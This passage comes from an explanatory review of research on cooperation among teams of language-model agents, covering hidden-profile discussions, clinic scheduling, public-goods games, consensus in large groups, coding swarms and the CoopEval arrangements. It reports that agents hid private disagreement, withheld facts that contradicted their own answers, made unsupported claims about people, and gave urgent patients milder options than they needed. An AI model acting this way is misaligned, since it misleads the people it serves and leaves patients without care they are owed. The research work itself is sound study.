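Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models in hidden-profile tasks. They measured "belief" by asking each agent separately for its private answer. Groups gained less from discussion the further their rate of hiding exceeded the limit. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced hiding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. Forcing agents to always agree with the majority nearly eliminated the gain from discussion. But forcing them never to agree with it helped only one of four models, GPT-4o mini, because the others already gave the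 same answer in public and in private.

Reasoning models hid their disagreement less often but adopted the majority's answer more readily, and groups gained more from discussion when reasoning was switched off. The reasoning models also shared facts that supported their own answer and withheld facts that contradicted it, much as people do. The agents could share at most one private fact per round and could not argue, so a freer discussion might work better.

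False information can also remain in a team's shared notes without affecting the current answer. *Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams on healthcare and disaster-response problems in which one agent had misleading information. On average, the teams answered 64.7% of the questions correctly but identified the unreliable agent only 14.3% of the time. For instance, a team may correctly answer a question about the north side of a city while its notes still contain a false claim about the east side.

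Such errors can affect later decisions. When Wan and colleagues asked for broader treatment plans based on notes that still contained false facts, 43% of the plans were inconsistent with those based on the correct facts. Splitting the facts among agents damaged the notes even when every agent was reliable. It reduced the quality of the notes by about 34% compared with having all the facts in one place, but reduced the share of correct answers by only 7–12%.

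Agents can introduce false facts even when none of them has been planted to lie. In the personal-assistant environment, Opus 5 teams made at least one unsupported claim about a person in 58% of runs, and Sonnet 5 teams did so in 53%. Paliskara and colleagues used another copy of Opus 5 to identify these claims and did not check its judgements against those of people.

### Acting on it

The clinic environment of *Worse Together* shows how agents can fail even when they have the facts. Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, and an agent has to give each one a routine patient's appointment in time, then rebook the routine patient. In a team, each caller has a separate agent. Paliskara and colleagues either put all the facts about a patient's urgency into one call (assembled) or spread them over two to five calls (scattered). The table shows how often the urgent patient got an appointment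 in time and the routine patient got a new one.

| Model | Assembled, coordinator | Assembled, team | Scattered, coordinator | Scattered, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83% | 71% | 85% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 85% | 60% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97% | 93% | 93% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 90% | 90% | 70% | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92% | 83% | 76% | 68% |

For GPT-5.6-sol, scattering the facts had little effect on the coordinator but lowered the team's result by 36 points, so the main problem was passing facts between agents. Sonnet 5's coordinator did much worse with scattered facts, even though every call reached it. Part of its difficulty must therefore have been combining the facts.

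Opus 5 teams did about equally well in both conditions, so missing facts explain little of their shortfall. For 57% of the patients they failed in the scattered condition, the agent handling the case had every fact about the patient's urgency by its last action. For 80%, some agent had all these facts by the end, although possibly too late to help.

These agents often chose a milder option than the situation called for. Opus 5 agents tended to book the patient on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5 agents often offered a waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department. Opus 5 teams that couldn't message each other succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 70% for teams that could. The teams without messaging still had shared patient notes, which may have been a better source of information than messages from dozens of other agents.

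An agent may also ignore a correct answer. Wang and colleagues gave some teams a solver, a program that calculates the best plan from the facts an agent has gathered. In the job-allocation task, the last plan the solver gave GPT-5.1 teams was worth 97% of the best possible plan on average. The agents never adopted it exactly, and their own plans were worth 76%.

Too much information can also be a problem. When Chu and Shen sent a reader agent a compressed manual with 1,024 entries, it found the right answer in 22 of 25 cases. It got all 25 right when it had more room to reason, or when the other agent sent only the relevant entry. *SILO-BENCH*, which covers 1,620 experiments with three models, likewise found that agents communicate actively but often fail to turn their messages into a correct joint result.

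In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) removed the need for messages. A robot and a simulated human did 1,000 household tasks, such as carrying plates to the kitchen. Whenever both were in the same room, the system could automatically share what each knew about where objects were, show each what the other was doing, or do both. The table gives results for the weakest and strongest of the four models.

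| What each agent receives | Llama 3.1 8B, success | DeepSeek V3.2, success | DeepSeek V3.2, unnecessary moves | DeepSeek V3.2, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.9% | 82.3% | 38.2% | 3,857 |
| Object locations | 54.3% | 82.2% | 34.8% | 2,951 |
| Partner's activity | 58.8% | 83.6% | 28.1% | 3,112 |
| Both | 62.3% | 82.4% | 27.5% | 2,794 |
| Both, and predicts partner's next action | 57.2% | 80.0% | 27.0% | 3,551 |

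Differences of one or two points in success may be chance, because Szlatincsán and colleagues ran each condition only once. DeepSeek took less time when it knew where the objects were, and it made fewer unnecessary moves when it could see its partner's activity. Llama did worse when object locations were the only information added. The system gave no source for the new information, so Llama may not have realised that its partner had moved an object when the object's location changed.

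Asking agents to predict their partner's next action lowered success in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 2 to 7 points. Prediction had helped in the ball-collecting task and the dining philosophers problem, where agents mainly had to avoid making the same choice. In a household, an agent that wrongly predicts that its partner will clear the table may leave the plates there.

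## How the number of agents changes cooperation

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups are bad at providing shared goods for themselves. One member of a large group makes little difference to the result, so each has almost no incentive to contribute. Many people have since treated it as a general rule that larger groups cooperate less.

For AI agents, this rule conflates three outcomes, and adding agents can improve one while worsening another. Agents cooperate when they give something up for the good of the group, agree when they settle on the same choice, and succeed when they finish the task. A thousand agents can agree on a bad answer, and a team can finish its work even if half its members do nothing.

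### The incentive to contribute

Take a public goods game with n players and a marginal return of m. Each player has one token a round and uses grim trigger, as in the four-player version. Each gets mn if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. A player who withholds while the others contribute gets 1 + m(n − 1).

Withholding therefore gains 1 − m once and loses mn − 1 in every later round. If δ is the chance of another round, a player can expect δ/(1 − δ) later rounds, so contributing is at least as good when:

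1 − m ≤ (mn − 1) × δ/(1 − δ)

Solving for δ gives the required chance of another round:

δ ≥ (1 − m) / (m(n − 1))

With four players and a marginal return of 0.4, this is 0.6/1.2, or 0.5. In larger groups, the result depends on how the marginal return changes.

| Players | Required chance, multiplier fixed at 1.6 | Required chance, marginal return fixed at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
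| 16 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 80 | 0.62 | 0.02 |

If the multiplier stays at 1.6 as the group grows, more players share the same pot, and the marginal return falls from 0.4 with four players to 0.1 with 16. This makes cooperation only slightly harder to sustain. The required chance of another round never rises above 1/1.6, or 0.625, so players who expect two more rounds on average could sustain cooperation in a group of any size.

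If the marginal return stays at 0.4 as the group grows, each token contributed still gives every player the same benefit, and more players receive it. Cooperation becomes much easier to sustain, because a player who ends it loses the contributions of many others.

Both cases occur among agents. Compute budgets are like the first, since the other agents have to divide the tokens that one agent frees. Fixing a bug in a code library is closer to the second, because the fix is worth as much to each agent whether 4 or 16 agents use the library.

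The formula assumes that players would carry out their threat to stop contributing if someone else does, which becomes less plausible as the group grows. Suppose the marginal return is 0.4, everyone has 20 tokens a round, and one player permanently stops contributing. In a group of four, the other three get 24 tokens each per round if they keep contributing and 20 if they stop too. In a group of 16, the other 15 get 120 each if they keep contributing and 20 if they stop. They have a much stronger reason to keep contributing, and a player who expects them to do so has no reason to contribute.

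### Experiments with groups of up to 100 people

Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, tested groups of 4 and 10 people with marginal returns of 0.30 and 0.75. People contributed less in larger groups if the marginal return fell as the group grew. When the return stayed the same, groups of 10 contributed at least as much as groups of 4.

Ten people is still a small group, so Isaac, Walker and Williams repeated the test with groups of up to 100 in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (1994). They ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students, who usually played ten rounds with 50 tokens in each. Paying so many people was expensive, so most students played for up to three extra points on their course grade. Their rounds lasted several days each.

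With a marginal return of 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than groups of 4 and 10, the opposite of what Olson's argument suggests. With a marginal return of 0.75, group size made no clear difference. In groups of 40, contributions fell to low levels only when the marginal return was 0.03.

Missed rounds complicate the comparison, because a student who didn't log in counted as contributing nothing. In the later rounds, roughly 40% of students in groups of 100 didn't log in, compared with as many as 60% in groups of four with the lower marginal return. Some of the difference in contributions may therefore reflect participation. But participation can't explain all of it, since three groups of 40 that played for cash in a single session contributed even more than those playing for course credit.

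Isaac and colleagues suggest that people contribute partly to encourage others to do the same. They calculated how much the others would have to give for a contributor to end up better off than if nobody gave anything. For each token the contributor gives, the others must give more than this many tokens each, on average:

(1 − m) / (m(n − 1))

This is the same expression as the required chance of another round, although it comes from a different argument. With a marginal return of 0.30, its value is 0.78 in a group of four and 0.02 in a group of 100. In a group of 40 with a marginal return of 0.03, it is 0.83, and contributions were about as low as in that group of four. Across all the groups, people gave more when the value was smaller, although the fit isn't perfect. With a marginal return of 0.75, the value falls from 0.11 to 0.003 as the group grows from 4 to 100, yet contributions did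 not change, perhaps because 0.11 was already low enough.

It is unclear whether language models would respond the same way. Most public goods experiments with them, such as those by Teo and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, used a single group size. In the collective-risk game, most models hardly reacted when their incentives changed, so a model might contribute its usual amount however many others are playing.

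### What gets harder with each added agent

Even when every agent is willing to cooperate, a larger group has more opportunities for something to go wrong.

| | 4 agents | 16 agents | 80 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents succeed, if each does so 95% of the time | 81% | 44% | 1.7% |
| All reports are correct, if each is wrong 2% of the time | 92% | 72% | 20% |
| Pairs that may need to communicate | 6 | 120 | 3,160 |

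The first row applies to tasks that fail if any agent fails. For 80 agents to do as well as four that each succeed 95% of the time, each of the 80 would have to succeed 99.7% of the time. The calculation also assumes that agents fail independently. Copies of one model are likely to fail on the same things, which makes it more likely that they all succeed together. If they always succeeded or failed together, a group of any size would succeed 95% of the time.

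Other tasks need only one agent to succeed, so adding agents helps. If each agent has an independent 20% chance of finding a solution, four agents will find one 59% of the time and 16 agents 97% of the time. Similarity is a drawback in these tasks, because agents that all look in the same place add little to the group's chance of success.

The second row extends the earlier false-alarm example, in which any report of defection ends cooperation for good. If each round has a 0.9 chance of being followed by another, cooperation lasts an average of about six rounds among four players, three among 16, and just over one among 80.

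Whether the threat still deters anyone depends on the marginal return. It works only if the chance that the game continues and all the reports are correct is at least as high as the formula requires. With 80 players, that chance is 18%, which is far below the 62% needed when the multiplier is fixed at 1.6 but well above the 2% needed when the marginal return is fixed at 0.4.

In the second case, the players can also be much more forgiving. Each player loses 620 tokens in a round when nobody contributes, but gains only 12 by withholding their own contribution. Defection would remain unprofitable even if the players ignored 85% of alarms and stopped contributing for just one round after each of the others, as long as they all ignored the same alarms.

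Each of n agents could talk to n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Few teams need every pair to talk. If 80 agents report to a separate coordinator, there are only 80 connections, although the coordinator may have too much to read. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a similar problem in systems that add the whole group's output to every agent's context, where each new agent gives all the others more to read.

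When more agents divide up a programming task of fixed size, each gets a smaller part, but the parts overlap more. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) explains that more agents then have to edit the same files and make consistent design choices, so more conflicts arise when software merges their work at the end. This fits the small *CooperBench* test, in which success fell with each added agent.

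The decline is not inevitable, however. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* also tested a system in which agents resolve each conflict as it arises. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this system solved 7 of 16 programming projects with up to two agents, 8 with up to four and 10 with up to eight. The cost rose in proportion to the number of agents.

### Inactive agents and separate files

Some agents in larger teams never act. In the compute-budget scenarios, Paliskara and colleagues counted how many agents in each peer-to-peer team took at least one action.

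| Model | Active agents in teams of 4 | Active agents in teams of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 82% | 25% |

The percentages fell sharply, but the number of active agents changed much less, from about 2.6 to 1.6 with Sonnet 5 and from 3.3 to 4 with GPT-5.6-sol. A few agents seemed to do the work regardless of team size.

The teams faced different scenarios, ten with 4 users, eight with 8 and seven with 16, so the jobs and budgets changed along with the number of agents, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Across all the runs, the lower scores of larger teams were associated with low participation, late starts and, above all, tokens spent on jobs that never finished. Paliskara and colleagues think no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. Jones's single-task teams had a similar problem with safety checks.

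Inactivity caused harm here because someone had to stop some of the jobs. In other settings, agents may do less because others have already done the work. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* tested groups of up to 128 agents that could search a shared store of each other's findings. On a web research task, eight agents together took only 5.4 times as many turns as a single agent, because they reused results instead of finding them again. Researchers therefore can't tell whether a fall in activity per agent is harmful unless they also check what was left undone.

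Agents can also stay busy while avoiding each other's work. Anthropic gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository. To change the shared program, an agent had to open a pull request, a proposal to merge its code.

As the swarms grew, the agents merged a smaller share of their pull requests. The drop was steepest for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In swarms of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they left most of them open, often because the changes conflicted.

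Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but largely because they didn't work together. Anthropic measured how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents. With these two models, the median agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files, so there was little for its changes to conflict with. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared a lot of code and merged most of their changes.

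A low level of sharing isn't necessarily a failure, since working on separate files can be a sensible way to divide a project. But the parts of a game have to fit together, and all the swarms produced poor games with confusing interfaces. Telling agents to take on fixed roles or follow a chief executive made little difference. The merge rate measures how well agents combined their code, not how good the game was, so a swarm could merge almost everything and still produce a poor game.

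### Agreement among up to 1,000 agents

Agents can still agree in far larger groups. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, randomly assigned each agent one of two meaningless options. One agent at a time then saw a list of the others' current choices and chose again. The prompt didn't ask the agents to agree, and they had no memory of earlier choices. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 under a slightly different title.

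Let x be the majority's lead as a share of the group, so a 60–40 split gives x = 0.2. For nine of the ten models, the chance that an agent chose the majority's option was close to:

½ × (1 + tanh(βx))

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β, the "majority force", measures how strongly a model follows the majority. If β is 0.5, an agent that sees a 60–40 split chooses the majority's option 55% of the time, so the lead tends to shrink. If β is 3.5, the agent chooses that option 80% of the time, and the lead grows until nearly all the agents agree.

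A stable majority can form only if β is above 1. Complete agreement within a reasonable time requires a higher β, roughly half the natural logarithm of the group size (about 3.5 for 1,000 agents). Below that level, the time needed for complete agreement grows exponentially with group size.

For most models, β fell as the group grew, so each had a size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, though the researchers ran GPT-4 Turbo only once at that size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached a limit at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. The limit rose steeply with a model's score on a general knowledge test, and all these models are now old, so current models may be able to agree in much larger groups.

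It is unclear why a model follows the majority less in a larger group. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the test on six models and found that agents followed a 75–25 majority every time, however long the list was, and became less reliable only when the majority was small. This suggests that the models had trouble identifying the larger side in a long list, in which case giving them the totals might remove the limit. But De Marzo and colleagues found no major difference when they tested the models on simple counting tasks of different lengths.

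These agents had no reason to hold out for either option, no private information and no right answer to find. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results show only that "a basic ingredient is in place" for working together. A strong pull towards the majority could even be harmful. In the hidden-profile tasks, it would help the group settle on the wrong option, because the facts everyone knew pointed to it. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* similarly warns about groups that agree completely on a wrong decision.

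*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of agents could settle on a number while all exchanging messages at once. Groups often failed even when no agent was trying to disrupt them and none cared which number they chose. Larger groups failed more often, usually because they stalled or ran out of time.

Several differences could account for the gap between the two studies. Agents that have to agree on a number have more than two options, and agents that all move at once can't react to each other's latest choice, a problem the dining philosophers also had. The model may also matter, since the agents that failed to agree on a number in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) ran on Qwen3-8B, a small model.

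In theory, a group's size alone doesn't have to prevent agreement. If agents follow a suitable algorithm and can all communicate, they can agree despite B saboteurs as long as the group has at least 3B + 1 members. For example, a group of four can tolerate one saboteur and a group of 16 can tolerate five. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* found that prompted language models can fail well within this limit, so the failures come from how the models try to reach agreement.

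### Tasks that gain from more agents

Finding security flaws in software suits a large group because agents can search different places, and one agent's failure doesn't ruin another's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find flaws in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, other agents searched assigned parts of the code independently.

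With Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (about ten per million), while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million (about three per million). However, about half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the core code that the independent agents had to search. Within the core code, the two approaches seemed about equally efficient. They found only 12 of the same flaws, so using both would have found more than using either alone.

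The swarm's agents also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which suggests that they benefited from working together. But Anthropic tested only one swarm size, so the experiment can't show whether 45 agents do better than ten with the same number of tokens.

Controlled comparisons support the idea that the task matters more than the number of agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave teams and single agents the same total number of steps. The table shows the average single-agent score and how far above or below it the teams scored.

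| Task | Single agent | Range across the four kinds of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software problems | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could read company filings while others looked at regulatory news and the effects on operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the item in three turns. Teams split these steps among agents and used much of their budget on messages about work that hardly needed dividing.

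Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The table shows that this threshold is only a rough guide. In the office tasks, one kind of team improved on the single agent, which already scored 63%. In the command-line tasks, the single agent scored well below 45%, but one kind of team did 19% worse than the single agent.

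The number of agents had no clear effect of its own in this study. But no system had more than four agents, so the result is weak evidence about teams of 16 or 80.

With the same model, a team of agents can do better than a single agent on one task and much worse on another. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested six multi-agent designs on ten benchmarks with GPT-4.1. Five did worse overall than a single agent. The sixth, EvoAgent, answered 79.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 76.7% for the single agent, but used 27% more tokens.

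ChatEval, a design in which agents discuss their answers, scored 85% on a test of following instructions, compared with 63% for the single agent. But it scored 4% on competition mathematics, where the single agent scored 49%. In one run on simpler maths problems, Fu and colleagues compared ChatEval's first answer with its final one in 371 cases. The answer changed from right to wrong in 36 cases and from wrong to right in 6.

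A fair comparison must also account for the extra computing a team uses. *PACE* (2026) pooled results from many studies and found that multi-agent systems beat a single agent making one attempt in 37% of 358 comparisons. When the single agent could also make several attempts, multi-agent systems won 24% of 360 comparisons. Half of the 358 comparisons came from one study, but multi-agent systems still did slightly worse on average when every study counted equally.

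Only some studies vary the number of agents while keeping the system the same. *SKIMIX* (2026) did so for exam-style questions, and *Agensh* (2026) for rebuilding existing software from scratch.

| Task | Number of agents | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice science questions | 1, 3, 5, 15 | 88%, 78%, 74%, 72% |
| Competition mathematics | 3, 5, 15 | 73%, 70%, 77% |
| Rebuilding five programs | 1, 8, 32, 128 | 19%, 21%, 27%, 29% |
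| Rebuilding pandoc, a document converter | 1, 128, 1,024 | 34%, 51%, 55% |

A science question has one answer and little work to divide, so extra agents mainly add opinions that the group has to reconcile. A large program has many parts that agents can build at the same time. The share of tests that the rebuilt programs passed kept increasing with group size, up to the largest groups.

The software gains took much more computing, however. Every group had six hours, so 128 agents could use up to 128 times as much computing as one agent, but they passed only about 50% more tests. Going from 128 agents to 1,024 added only four percentage points on pandoc. The gains could be worth the extra computing if time is short, but they don't show that the agents used it well.

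Adding agents seems to stop helping sooner when the total budget is fixed. *MECoBench* (2026) tested one to five agents sharing a fixed number of steps in simulated physical environments. Performance generally rose at first, levelled off and then fell. Larger teams lost less performance on tasks with many objects, where there was more work to divide. In web searches, *AgentFugue* (2026) found that the quality of each agent's work stopped improving at about five agents, even though they had no shared step limit.

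These studies measure whether a team finishes a task that all its members want done. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that the rules for scaling up agent systems have so far come from tests without users. A group order for 16 people is a larger task than one for four, but each new agent also brings a user who may want something different. Splitting the work among more agents doesn't settle those differences.

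## Arrangements that restore cooperation, and what each requires

When agents can gain by breaking their word, getting them to cooperate requires a change in their situation, not just more messages. Agents can meet the same partners again, see how others have behaved, hand their decisions to a third party or sign contracts. The operator can also appoint a lead, rewrite the agents' instructions or have the software block certain actions.

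### Four arrangements compared

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested four arrangements on the same games with the same models.

| Arrangement | How it works | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same agents play again and can respond to earlier moves | Agents see their partners' past moves and expect enough further rounds |
| Reputation | Agents change partners every round and see a record of each new partner's moves | A reliable shared record, and identities that agents can't discard |
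| Mediation | Agents can let a third party choose for them, under a plan they have all read | A mediator that can act for the agents and will keep to its plan |
| Contracts | Agents agree on payments that depend on what each of them does | Someone who can observe the acts and collect the payments |

Tewolde and colleagues prove one theorem about all four arrangements. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, as players in the prisoner's dilemma prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, then each arrangement has an equilibrium with that outcome's payoffs. No player gains by changing strategy alone at any point, even after someone has broken the plan, so the players would carry out any threat the equilibrium relies on. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of another round, and the proof for reputation assumes that players can trace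 one another's histories back without limit.

The theorem doesn't rule out bad outcomes. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium under every arrangement, so agents have to find the better one.

The experiment used four social dilemmas: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, a trust game and a traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to entrust more money to another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns it minus 2. Both would do well at 5 each, but each gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 2.

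The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each had instructions to maximise its own points, and together they made more than 50,000 decisions in mixed groups. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation they achieved. Zero means they did no better than if everyone had defected, and 100% means they did as well as if everyone had cooperated.

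| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | – |
| Reputation, with former partners' records | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | – |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
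| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated users who move to better-performing models. At each of 1,000 steps, the models that earned most against the current mix became more common. With no arrangement in place, this eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. Under repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured cooperation, because agents that couldn't use the arrangement well earned less and became rarer. The models did not learn during the simulation. The result depends on cooperators earning more than others, which isn't guaranteed. In the collective-risk game, selection within a single group had favoured a model that left everyone worse off.

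### Repetition and changing partners

After each round there was an 80% chance of another, so players could expect four more rounds on average. In this prisoner's dilemma, a player who defected against a cooperator gained 1 point once and could lose 1 point in every later round. Players therefore had a strong incentive to cooperate, and two-player groups mostly did.

The three-player public goods game went much worse. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often withheld their contributions in the first round, before they had seen anyone else do so. Punishment is also harder to target with three players, since a player who stops contributing because of one free rider hurts the third player too.

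Repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation even when agents can talk. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

Cooperation fell from 59% to 32% when partners changed every round. It fell further, to 23%, when agents could also see how their partner's former partners had behaved. In theory the longer record should help, because an agent that defected last round may have been cheating a cooperator or punishing a cheat, and other agents can distinguish the two only by seeing the former partner's record.

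The agents made little use of this distinction. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. An agent in such a system could do better by discarding a good reputation and registering under a new name.

In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the records were hard to interpret and that the agents had no way to agree on a norm for judging them. A marketplace that turned each history into a simple rating might get better results. The experiment tested only two forms of reputation, so it provides little evidence about others.

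The ranking also depends on the kind of game. In a stag hunt where the best outcome gave a payoff of 5, the models averaged 3.67 with no arrangement, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediation, 4.79 with repetition, and 4.96 and 4.89 with the two forms of reputation. Contracts helped least, largely because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B still had trouble coordinating. A contract may be an unnecessary complication when agents only need confidence in their partners.

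### Handing the decision to a mediator

In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator can cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate to it, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. In CoopEval's version of the game, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

If the other player delegates, a player gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by staying out, because the mediator then defects on the other player's behalf. If the other player stays out, delegating has the same result as defecting directly. A self-interested player therefore never does worse by delegating than by defecting, and does better if the other player also delegates.

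When a mediator makes the agents' moves for them, nobody has to watch for cheating, but the agents must give it control over those moves. If it only recommends a move, each agent can ignore the recommendation and still gain by defecting.

In the experiment, each agent proposed a mediator and the group voted on the proposals. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposals made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate to the mediator. The rate was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games. Even when the winning proposal was sound, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not always delegate. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best choice but still picked at random to "stay unpredictable".

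Mediation would be more fragile in larger groups. If the mediator cooperates only when every agent delegates to it, a single agent can prevent cooperation by not delegating. The mediator could cooperate even when a few agents don't delegate, but then each agent would have a reason not to. The largest group in the experiment had three players, so these difficulties barely arose.

### Paying for defection

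A contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose both players in the same prisoner's dilemma agree that a lone defector will pay the cooperator an amount t. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 3 − t. Against a defector, cooperating earns t and defecting earns 1. Cooperating is better in both cases if t is more than 1. The table shows the payoffs when t is 1.5.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
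|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

A player no longer needs to trust the other, expect another round or know the other's history. If both cooperate, no money changes hands.

Everything now depends on who observes the acts and enforces the payment. In CoopEval, the software saw every move and transferred the points automatically. A real observer makes mistakes. Suppose it reports a defector with probability p and wrongly reports a cooperator with probability f, and each player it reports pays t to the other. Cooperating costs a player 1 point in the game but lowers the chance of having to pay from p to f. It is worthwhile if:

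(p − f) × t > 1

With an observer that catches 90% of defections and wrongly accuses 5% of cooperators, a payment of 1.2 is enough. If it catches only 50% and wrongly accuses 30%, the payment has to be more than 5. A wrongly accused cooperator would then end up with less than −3, so many users would sensibly refuse to sign.

Some acts are much easier to observe than others. A shared program can check whether an agent's code passed the tests by noon, but it can't easily check whether the agent tried hard or left its teammates a confusing design. The system must also be able to collect penalties, because an agent with no deposit can accept a contract, defect and disappear.

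The agents usually wrote good contracts for simple games. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts ensured that contributing would never earn less than withholding. The equivalent figure for the prisoner's dilemma was 81%. The trust game was harder because the players have different roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 83% of the time, and the other models between 50% and 67%.

Contracts can also shift the gains from one agent to another. Averaged over the four games, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of the gain it would have made if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed. The margin of error on that figure is very wide, but a user would want to know about the risk before letting an agent sign a contract.

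### A lead for shared budgets

Contracts and mediators require infrastructure that most shared workspaces lack. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues tried simpler changes to the teams that had done worse than a single coordinator.

For the compute budget, one arrangement added a lead with no jobs of its own, while each user kept a separate agent. In some versions, only the lead could stop or resize jobs, and in others it could only advise. At every team size, every version achieved more of the best possible value than the ordinary team, by 13 to 57 percentage points. A lead also told to rank jobs strictly by value even beat the coordinator in teams of four and eight, though not in teams of 16.

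The comparison with the coordinator is a little unfair. Every lead had instructions to put tokens where they would do the most good rather than aim for equal shares, while the coordinator's message said only to do its best for everyone. Ranking by value also requires someone to accept that a user may get nothing. The lead's instructions called this "a normal, defensible outcome", but that user may disagree.

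The same idea could backfire in the merge queue, where four changes compete for testing time before a release. These are the results for the hardest scenario, as a share of the best plan's value.

| Change to the peer-to-peer team | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 55% |
| Lead without guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Lead, and everyone knows the manager's priorities | 45% | 67% |
| The same, and the lead drops the last change at the start | 95% | 96% |
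| No lead, everyone knows the priorities, and the owner of the last change stands down | 83% | 95% |

A lead without guidance made both models' teams worse, possibly because agents waited for decisions while the only test machine stood idle. Stating the priorities helped Sonnet 5 teams, but a clear decision to leave one change out helped far more.

Opus 5 agents did not need a lead, since they had already reached 97% when they knew only the manager's priorities. Adding the instruction to stand down reduced this to 83%. In the two easier scenarios, Opus 5 teams with that instruction scored 80% and 79%, below the 89% and 91% of ordinary teams, while Sonnet 5 teams with the same instruction scored 100% in both. Most of these figures come from five or fewer runs, so their exact sizes are uncertain, but a rule that one model needs may lower another's scores.

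### Instructions for the clinic

In the clinic, agents often knew that a patient was urgent but offered a later appointment or a waiting list. Paliskara and colleagues gave every agent three instructions:

- Don't close an urgent patient's call with anything less than a same-day visit, unless a clinician has said that the patient can wait.
- Act on information about a patient even if it comes from another caller, such as a relative.
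- Book the appointment before doing anything else.

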